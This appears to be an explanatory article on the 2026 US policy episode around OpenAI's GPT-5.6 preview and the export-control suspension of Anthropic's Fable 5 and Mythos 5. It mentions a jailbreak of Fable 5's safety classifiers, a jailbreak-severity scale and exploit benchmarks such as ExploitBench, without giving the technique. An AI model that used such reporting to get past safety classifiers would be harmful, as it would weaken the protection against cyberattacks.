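# The reported US government clearance of GPT-5.6 in July 2026

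## The rules and events that came before the request

GPT-5.6 is a family of AI models (Sol, Terra and Luna) from the American company OpenAI. On 26 June 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI released the models to only about 20 organisations, all approved by the government. OpenAI's announcement called this a limited preview and said that the company planned a general release within weeks and that such a process should not become the long-term default. News reports on 7 and 8 July said the Trump administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July. A White House official denied that the administration had given permission or that OpenAI had needed it.

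No federal statute sets up a general system for approving the release of frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability when they are released. In June 2026 the government had voluntary testing agreements with the main developers and an executive order, less than four weeks old, whose central provisions agencies had not yet carried out. Two weeks before the limited preview began, the Commerce Department had relied on neither and instead used export law against Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival, and Anthropic had withdrawn its two newest models worldwide.

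### The agencies involved

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has the main responsibility for testing commercial models. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and, as MeriTalk reported, complained that national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation. A NIST page lists the centre's duties under a still later name, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and none of them gives it the power to stop a release. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, acts as industry's main point of contact in government, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and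 chemical weapons.

The Commerce Department has a much stronger legal power through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. BIS can forbid a company to supply a product to foreigners without a licence, and violators can face civil and criminal penalties.

Concerns raised by two White House offices led to the request to OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), which relays a report in The Information. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) advises the president on cybersecurity, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises on science and technology. Neither office issues licences for AI models.

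The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps defend government networks. It is part of the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. Under the June executive order, the NSA's director decides which models the government's new early-access scheme covers.

### From mandatory reports to voluntary tests

Under President Joe Biden, the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required developers of the largest models to report large training runs and the results of safety tests to the government, but did not require them to wait for a response. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office. A second order, in the Federal Register (2025), directed officials to review every policy and rule that had resulted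 from Biden's order. According to AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179*, the reporting duty lapsed.

Voluntary testing continued under the new administration. Anthropic and OpenAI had made agreements with the AI Safety Institute in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to suit the administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the original agreements gave the government access to each company's major new models before and after public release. They did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover other frontier developers.

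On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, and the administration's interest in the subject grew quickly. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely, and had therefore given a preview version only to a group of technology and security firms, under the name Project Glasswing, so they could strengthen their defences first. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, floated a licensing system like the Food and Drug Administration's for medicines. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive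 Order*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recounts that the industry and other parts of the White House resisted the idea.

The White House was meanwhile trying to influence who could use Mythos. In late April, it told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to add about 70 companies to the roughly 50 organisations that already had access, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Its objections concerned security and a shortage of computing power. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson denied that computing power was a constraint and said the company was discussing the additional parties with the government. On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic announced a larger expansion, to about 150 new organisations,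 in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). No licensing rule required these talks, which were under way two months before OpenAI's limited preview.

On 5 May CAISI extended its testing agreements to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after release, and to test in classified settings. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure what a model could do if someone got past its refusals. Evaluators from other agencies can take part through a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes. By 5 May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

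OpenAI was already taking part in this kind of testing. Also on 5 May, *OpenAI provided GPT-5.5 to US for national security testing, executive said* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the OpenAI executive Chris Lehane had written on LinkedIn that the company had given the government early access to GPT-5.5, the model before GPT-5.6. The GPT-5.5 system card, which sets out OpenAI's safety tests, lists a CAISI evaluation of the model's biological capabilities. The government had therefore had early access to an OpenAI model before June, and the new part of the GPT-5.6 request was the limit on customers.

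### The postponed May draft

By May the administration had drafted an executive order that would make early access more formal. On 20 May the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing in the Oval Office the next afternoon. About three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already in the air, the White House called it off. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the text and "really thought that could have been a blocker", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026).

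Accounts of what changed Trump's mind differ in detail, but they all name David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been his AI adviser until March. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites an official who said Sacks telephoned the president that morning and derailed the order. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become de facto licensing, in which companies need the government's consent in practice though no law requires it, and that the delay would help China. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also lobbied against the order. Politico gave a more mundane explanation as well, that some chief executives could not come and planned to send deputies. On the other side, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged Trump days earlier to require testing of advanced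 models.

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the full leaked draft, which is nearly identical to the order that Trump signed on 2 June, this time without a ceremony. The May draft let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, but the June order cut this to 30 days. Industry leaders had reportedly wanted 14, according to The Record.

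The clause against licensing was identical in both versions, so Sacks's fear of licensing cannot have come from the lack of a disclaimer. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who credited Sacks with shortening the window and with keeping the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. Ryan Baasch, a deputy director of the National Economic Council, had pushed for the language on licensing.

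### Section 3 of the June executive order

Most of the June executive order concerns the government's own defences. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening federal networks and to set up a clearinghouse under the Treasury for government and industry to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Section 3 is the part that concerns the release of models, and its text appears in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026).

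Section 3 gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to build the system. The departments were the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They had to consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science and technology adviser, and the Commerce Secretary (through the director of NIST). The ONCD and the Commerce Department therefore had only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI.

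First, the agencies must develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations and set a threshold on them. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't specify the threshold or list the tests. It covers only cyber capabilities, so a model with alarming skills in biology but ordinary ones in hacking would fall outside it. The director of the NSA has the power to designate a model, but must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Department of War.

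The agencies must also design a voluntary framework with developers. It must let a developer ask the government, while a model is still under development, whether the model counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release "to other trusted partners", under protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as power and banking. The partners are organisations that can use the model before the general public.

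The order counts the 30-day period back from the release to trusted partners, which comes before public release. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, an Associated Press report, instead described a review of up to a month before public release, as did much other coverage. A developer that followed the whole sequence would give the model to the government, then to selected partners, and then to everyone else. The order puts no limit on the partner stage and no condition on public release. The 30 days are also not a waiting period that ends in a verdict. The Brennan Center, in *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), asks what happens if the period runs out while officials are still testing, or while they and the company disagree about a flaw. It appears that the company may go ahead, at the risk of angering the government.

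Section 3 of the order ends with a disclaimer that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permission requirement for the development, publication, release or distribution of new AI models. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) repeats the promise but omits the words "in this section", which makes it sound broader than it is. The disclaimer means that section 3 gives agencies no new power to impose such a requirement, but they keep any powers they have under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also says that the order creates no right a company could enforce in court, so a developer that felt forced to seek permission could not sue on the basis of the disclaimer.

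Commentators disagreed about how much the order would do. Senator Bernie Sanders thought it did almost nothing to protect Americans, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said it was not really voluntary. CSIS expected little practical change because the main developers already had agreements with CAISI. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but worried that the government could use the NSA director's discretion against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic. The Brennan Center doubted the agencies' capacity because CISA had lost a third of its staff and had no Senate-confirmed head.

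Those objections concerned a system that did not yet exist. When OpenAI began its limited preview on 26 June, the deadline for the benchmarks and the framework was five weeks away.

### How an export control removed two models

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests for dangerous help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing.

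Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration. Officials first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the models, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's account, reports that he forbade the company to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a Commerce Department licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties.

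An export control requires a company to get government permission before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or foreign people. The main American rules for products with both civilian and military uses are the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers under a 2018 statute. They have long covered more than shipments across a border. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its own office, the law can treat this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by sending it a confidential "is informed" letter, without first consulting the public as it would for an ordinary regulation. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable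 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the letter to Anthropic as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

Under the directive, American citizens and permanent residents could have kept both models, but Anthropic would have had to tell them apart from everyone else immediately, among hundreds of millions of users. Quartz (2026) reported that the company had roughly 90 minutes' notice. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would have to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying, and Anthropic later explained that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Checking each account holder's passport would not have been enough, because many businesses had built the models into their own products and internal tools. A foreign employee of an American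 customer could be using Fable 5 without logging in to an Anthropic service. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, including people the company might need to repair the fault.

Transformer argued that the government knew this and wanted Fable 5 off the market for Americans too. An official gave that reading some support by telling Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. Concern about foreign users alone would not explain that condition. But Lutnick's letter did not order a general shutdown, and Reddie (2026) acknowledged in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Anthropic may have had its own political reasons for switching everything off.

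It is doubtful that export law reaches this far. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, fit the category of exportable technology well enough. But users of Fable 5 only send prompts over the internet and get answers back, while the weights stay on a server. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the government's legal framework plausible on its face, but noted that export controls had not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

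Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also points out that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and that BIS wrote in 2016 that merely potential access is not a release. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. The essay compares this to ordinary software, where engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from the version that a computer runs. The regulations still exclude the version that a computer runs from the rule on deemed exports. If the possibility of laborious copying does not count as a release for software, it is hard to see why it should for an AI model.

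The essay also points out that one of the provisions cited in Lutnick's letter deals with military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, whereas his ban applied to foreigners of every nationality. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Sacks, defending the administration, said that a jailbreak had made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and exposed only minor flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tried could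 do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was testing its own product, but if the results were sound, the dangerous capability described in the Amazon report was already available to anyone with a subscription to a rival service, which the government was not restricting.

That difference in treatment led some observers to suspect a grudge. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labeled the company a "supply chain risk". *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, who could not tell whether the government was waging a legal campaign against Anthropic or being extremely cautious about national security. It also quotes a post on X by Peter Girnus,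 a cybersecurity researcher, who argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it eventually. The suspicion matters for what came next because OpenAI would have had little to fear from a measure that applied only to Anthropic.

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence. It warned that if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough for a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model.

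### The terms of the models' return

The government lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June, the day OpenAI began its limited preview, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the safeguards were good enough for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. An annex listed these organisations. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use the model. For four days, each company supplied a model to a list of organisations known to the government, although Anthropic's list was binding under export law and OpenAI's was based on a request. Quartz reported that OpenAI and the administration considered GPT-5.6 as capable as Mythos 5.

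On 30 June Lutnick lifted the rest of the controls, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned to users around the world. Mythos 5 remained restricted, and Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government over which other partners could have it. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick tied the decision to commitments by Anthropic. DW reported that these included a promise to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases and passed blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, but also caused more false alarms during ordinary programming.

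The company also made broader commitments. It promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic engineers on hand during the tests. It would also notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks, share its misuse reports before publication, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common voluntary standard for all frontier developers. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it had begun to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would account for how much a technique adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it.

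None of these terms deals with nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep the models from foreign nationals, which was the ban's stated aim, and on 1 July foreigners could use Fable 5 exactly as before. This is the best evidence for Transformer's view that the ban on foreigners was a way to get the model withdrawn and repaired. It is also unclear whether the model needed repair. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, which its export bureau had treated as a threat to national security.

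The legal form of the return also differs from Commerce Secretary Lutnick's description of it. In his letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he withdrew a requirement rather than granting a licence, telling Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. On X, however, he wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". He wrote this four weeks after the president had signed an order that disclaimed any requirement for such approval, and while OpenAI was waiting to release GPT-5.6 to the public.

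## The request to OpenAI and the limited preview

OpenAI began showing GPT-5.6 to officials around the last week of May, before Trump signed the June executive order and about two weeks before Anthropic withdrew its models. This date is inferred from Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, which reported on 26 June that the company had been previewing the model with the government for the past month, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met with the White House in early June as part of that. Newsquawk's *Trump Administration asks OpenAI to stagger release of new model*, a summary of an article in The Information, also says that OpenAI's staff had been working with government agencies for a month. It is unclear whether officials could use the model themselves then or only saw demonstrations.

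OpenAI already knew what sort of system the White House was planning. On 19 May the ONCD briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Reflection AI and other developers on the draft executive order, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). The briefing was about the order, not GPT-5.6. The signing fell through two days later, so OpenAI had no official procedure to follow when it first showed officials the new model. The disclosure was voluntary, as it had been for GPT-5.5.

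Anthropic's withdrawal on 12 June therefore came while OpenAI's talks were already under way, but it gave OpenAI a reason to want the government's explicit agreement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which relays details from The Information, Anthropic had also worked with the government to look for security flaws in Fable 5, and officials did not object when it announced the release. Lutnick's letter arrived three days after the launch.

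### The request and the call from Lutnick

According to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, the ONCD and the OSTP asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release, while the administration built its system for testing new models. Neither office published the request, and its exact date is unknown. OpenAI had received it by Wednesday 24 June, when Altman told employees about it in a question-and-answer session. The Information, the technology news site that broke the story, reported that Altman said the government had asked for a staggered release and that agreeing was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible.

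Altman also spoke to Lutnick that Wednesday, and accounts of the conversation differ. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had already told senior officials about its plan for a limited release when Lutnick called and warned the company not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos*, which draws on the same article in The Information, reported that he warned against releasing the model to the public without prior approval. Axios reported that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

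On The Decoder's reading, Lutnick may have been trying to hold back even the limited preview, which began two days later. Several more agencies may have signed off in that time, but it seems more likely that his warning was about the general release.

In all three accounts, Lutnick wanted approval, which the June executive order did not require. CNN's report, reprinted by Hiru News, described confusion among AI companies about who was directing policy, because the request to OpenAI came from the White House and the recent ban on Anthropic's models came from Lutnick's Commerce Department. After the call, OpenAI was dealing with Lutnick as well as two White House offices that could not license a model.

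Altman described the arrangement in a memo to staff on Thursday 25 June, and The Information published its story the same day. He wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". He hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later" if all went well, and the public got the models exactly two weeks after the memo. He also wrote that OpenAI had told the government that this was not its preferred long-term arrangement, and that the company would work with officials and the rest of the industry on "a more sustainable approach for future releases".

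The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* noted that the name of the model, the approval of customers and the agencies involved all rested at that point on Altman's account to staff and on unnamed sources. OpenAI publicly confirmed the request on Friday 26 June. The White House neither confirmed nor denied it; an official told CNN only that the administration continued "to collaborate with frontier AI labs" on the challenges of scaling the technology. Public knowledge of the approval of customers therefore comes from OpenAI and anonymous sources.

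Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. That is probably right for launches, though the White House had already tried in April to limit who could use Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic had chosen to keep Mythos from the public, whereas OpenAI wanted to sell GPT-5.6 to everyone.

### How organisations got access

At a briefing on 26 June, OpenAI executives said that the company had sent the government a list of customers and then received feedback on it. They said they could not share details of how the White House was approving the names. WIRED covered the briefing in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. The Fortune article *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes the procedure the same way. Tom's Hardware wrote that the government had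 handpicked the customers, which overstates the government's role, since OpenAI proposed them.

OpenAI used softer language in public than Altman had used with his staff. Its launch announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), describes the first users as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". On its own, that phrase could mean that OpenAI merely told officials whom it had chosen. Altman's memo and the executives' briefing both suggest that OpenAI waited for an answer before giving a customer access. It is not known which office gave the answers, what criteria it applied, how long it took or whether it turned anyone down.

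OpenAI had not named any of the roughly 20 customers, according to *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that OpenAI did not disclose what kinds of organisations they were. Without the names, or at least the industries, outsiders cannot tell whether the list served to protect critical infrastructure, as the June executive order intends for trusted partners.

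The approved organisations could use all three models, and versions with relaxed safeguards were also available. Access was through OpenAI's API, which lets businesses build the models into their own software, and Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI did not include ChatGPT, the product most people use, in the preview. Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reported that the models were also available through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud platform for AI models.

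On the same day, the government allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Despite its legal ban, Anthropic could serve about five times as many organisations as OpenAI. Anthropic had a head start from Project Glasswing, but the size of OpenAI's list is still hard to explain by the danger of GPT-5.6 alone.

Unlike the directive to Anthropic, access to the limited preview does not appear to have depended on nationality. OpenAI's announcement mentions no rule against foreign organisations, and its executives told reporters that they planned to add customers the following week, including some international partners. This plan suggests that the first group was mostly or entirely American, but OpenAI did not say so.

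It is less clear how much the list grew, because OpenAI expected to expand it in the week beginning 29 June but published no new total. On 8 July, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) still described a preview for about 20 vetted partners, though that figure may date from launch day. The first dated evidence of a wider preview is a social media post from the evening of 7 July, in which OpenAI wrote that it was "expanding preview access globally now". Hall reported the post for the technology site 9to5Mac in *OpenAI shares update on GPT-5.6 availability after holding back release*. The public release was then two days away, so many of the organisations that joined late can have had the models only briefly before everyone else.

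### OpenAI's expectations and objections

Axios reported that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not anticipated that the government would have to approve each customer or that the release would start with only about 20. OpenAI therefore objected to how strict the limits were and to who set them. It had accepted gradual releases before. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had restricted an earlier specialist model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted security teams.

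In its announcement of 26 June, OpenAI wrote that it had chosen stronger safeguards and "a phased release" because the models were a jump in capability and benchmarks cannot capture every way in which people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It also wanted to learn during the preview whether the safeguards got in the way of legitimate work. Roytburg and Nolan reported that human testers would spend two more weeks attacking the safeguards before the general launch. OpenAI might therefore have held the models back for part of that time even without the government's request, so it is difficult to say how much of the delay the government caused. Without the request, though, OpenAI would presumably have given more customers access and would not have asked permission for each one.

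In the same announcement, OpenAI said that "this kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, developers, businesses, "cyber defenders, and global partners". The point about defenders is the most substantial, because it implies that the restriction could work against its own purpose. A model that helps attackers find flaws in software also helps the people who repair them, and limiting access to 20 organisations shuts out nearly all of both groups. The argument depends on whether the model helps defenders more than attackers. OpenAI thought that it did, but the company was assessing its own product and stood to profit from a wide release.

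OpenAI wrote that it complied because this was the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". According to Axios, the company said that the government knew about its plans for a broad launch and supported them, as long as the additional testing raised no concerns. OpenAI also said that it was working with the administration on the framework in the June executive order and on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

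OpenAI presented the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to what had happened to Anthropic. A person familiar with the company's thinking told WIRED that it was not happy about the delay but believed it was temporary. The executives at the briefing blamed the timing, since the order promised a voluntary framework that did not exist yet. A source likewise told CNN that it was a "strange moment" with no real federal rules for new models.

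### "Mythos-like" capability as the reason

Anonymous sources also gave the reason for the request. One told Axios that the government had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, not because it was suddenly becoming more heavy-handed. According to this source, officials wanted to be sure that any company with a model this powerful had adequate safeguards. CNN's source said that OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos.

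The comparison is vague because Anthropic had made two models called Mythos by then. OpenAI's announcement compared Sol, the most powerful GPT-5.6 model, with April's Mythos Preview and called Sol competitive on a test of exploiting software flaws. Quartz took the comparison to mean Mythos 5, while Roytburg and Nolan judged Sol slightly behind Mythos 5.

OpenAI had also just released another model with comparable hacking ability, apparently without any trouble. On 22 June, two days before Altman told his staff about the limited preview, it updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security companies and researchers. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that the updated model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which measures whether an AI agent can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. The White House did not respond to questions about it.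 If Mythos-level hacking ability had been enough to bring the government in, this model should have qualified. The government probably stepped in over GPT-5.6 partly because OpenAI meant to sell it to the public, whereas the cyber model was intended for security professionals.

The comparison with Mythos also doesn't easily explain why the preview covered the two smaller models. OpenAI described Terra as performing competitively with GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, and Luna as its cheapest model. It did report that both had improved at cyber tasks, so officials may have had a specific concern. Alternatively, the two sides may have treated the three models as one product.

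### The dates and the phrase "month-long standoff"

Some accounts call the episode a month-long standoff, and some date the restriction on OpenAI to the middle of June. The calendar supports neither.

| Period | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's briefings of officials before the launch | late May to 26 June | about a month |
| From the signing of the June executive order to the start of the preview | 2 June to 26 June | 24 days |
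| From Anthropic's withdrawal to the public release of GPT-5.6 | 12 June to 9 July | 27 days |
| From Altman's talk to staff to the public release | 24 June to 9 July | 15 days |
| Limited preview | 26 June to 9 July | 13 days |

The mid-June restriction applied to Anthropic. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.6, so it had no customers to cut off from it. OpenAI expected that it might have to stagger the launch, which suggests that officials may have raised the idea of a limited release with the company before 24 June. But The Information's story of 25 June was the first public report of a request, and the limit on customers took effect the next day.

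"Month-long" fairly describes the briefings, during which the two sides had no known dispute. The limited preview lasted less than two weeks, until OpenAI released the models widely on Thursday 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The briefings and preview together lasted about six weeks. The only other interval close to a month runs from Anthropic's withdrawal to OpenAI's public release, but that combines two companies' cases.

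The preview ran from day 24 to day 37 of the 60 days that the June executive order allowed for designing a framework, so it ended before the government had to finish the rules. OpenAI still roughly followed the order's sequence, with about a month of previews for the government, then a period for trusted partners, then public release. The match was only partial, because agencies still had until August to produce the classified test for covered models. The order also calls for choosing partners jointly, whereas Altman described the government approving each customer.

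"Negotiation under pressure" seems closer than "standoff", which suggests that neither side gave ground, because OpenAI did. There is no report that it threatened to release the models without agreement or that the government issued an order against it. On 9 July Altman told CNBC that he had had a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). The talks may have been less friendly than that, since Altman's new product was going on sale that day, which gave him every reason to sound friendly, and Lutnick had issued a warning two weeks earlier. "Standoff" suits Anthropic's case better, because Anthropic publicly disputed the government's evidence and Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days, nearly a week longer than the whole GPT-5.6 preview.

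## What was tested, and what the tests showed

The limited preview raised the questions of how much GPT-5.6 could help someone attack computer systems and how well its safeguards would hold when people tried to get past them. The two have to be judged together, because a capable model with strong safeguards may be safer to sell than a weaker one with poor safeguards. Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI and outside testers it invited. OpenAI published this evidence in the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June and in a revised version, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), with the public launch on 9 July.

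### The three models and OpenAI's danger levels

Sol, the most capable of the three models, costs five times as much as Luna, the cheapest. Terra's price is in between. Sol has a setting called ultra, which by default runs four copies of the model in parallel on one task.

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide how much protection a model needs. The framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do so by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make a system do something its owner did not intend.

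The Critical level is much harder to reach. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems". It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

OpenAI rated all three models High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. It had never before given a High rating to the smaller models in a family, which may be why the preview covered Terra and Luna. But it had already treated GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, as High in cybersecurity.

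### Turning known flaws into attacks

Two of the tests measure whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. ExploitBench uses 41 old flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets the vulnerable source code, a short description of the bug and the fix, but no example of an attack. The test checks for 16 achievements, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. The model has five attempts at each flaw, and its score is the share of the 16 achievements that it manages in at least one attempt, averaged over all 41 flaws. A score of 73.5% therefore doesn't mean the model fully exploited 73.5% of the flaws.

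ExploitGym is stricter and gives no credit for partial progress. Of its 869 challenges, 502 involve ordinary programs, 181 involve V8 and 186 involve the core of the Linux operating system. The model starts with an input that triggers the bug and must turn it into an exploit that runs unauthorised code. To succeed, it must retrieve a secret it could not otherwise reach, and a second AI system checks that it used the intended flaw and not a shortcut.

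The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), gives scores on these and two other tests. In SEC-Bench Pro, a model must find and reproduce flaws in browser software from limited information. The capture-the-flag test is a set of 63 hacking puzzles.

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 73.5% | 52.9% | 33.2% | 47.9% | 74.2% | 78% |
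| ExploitGym | 33.7% | 23.2% | 12.4% | 15.1% | not given | not given |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 71.2% | 57.7% | 48.9% | 45.8% | not given | not given |
| Capture the flag | 96.7% | 91.8% | 85.2% | 88.1% | not given | not given |

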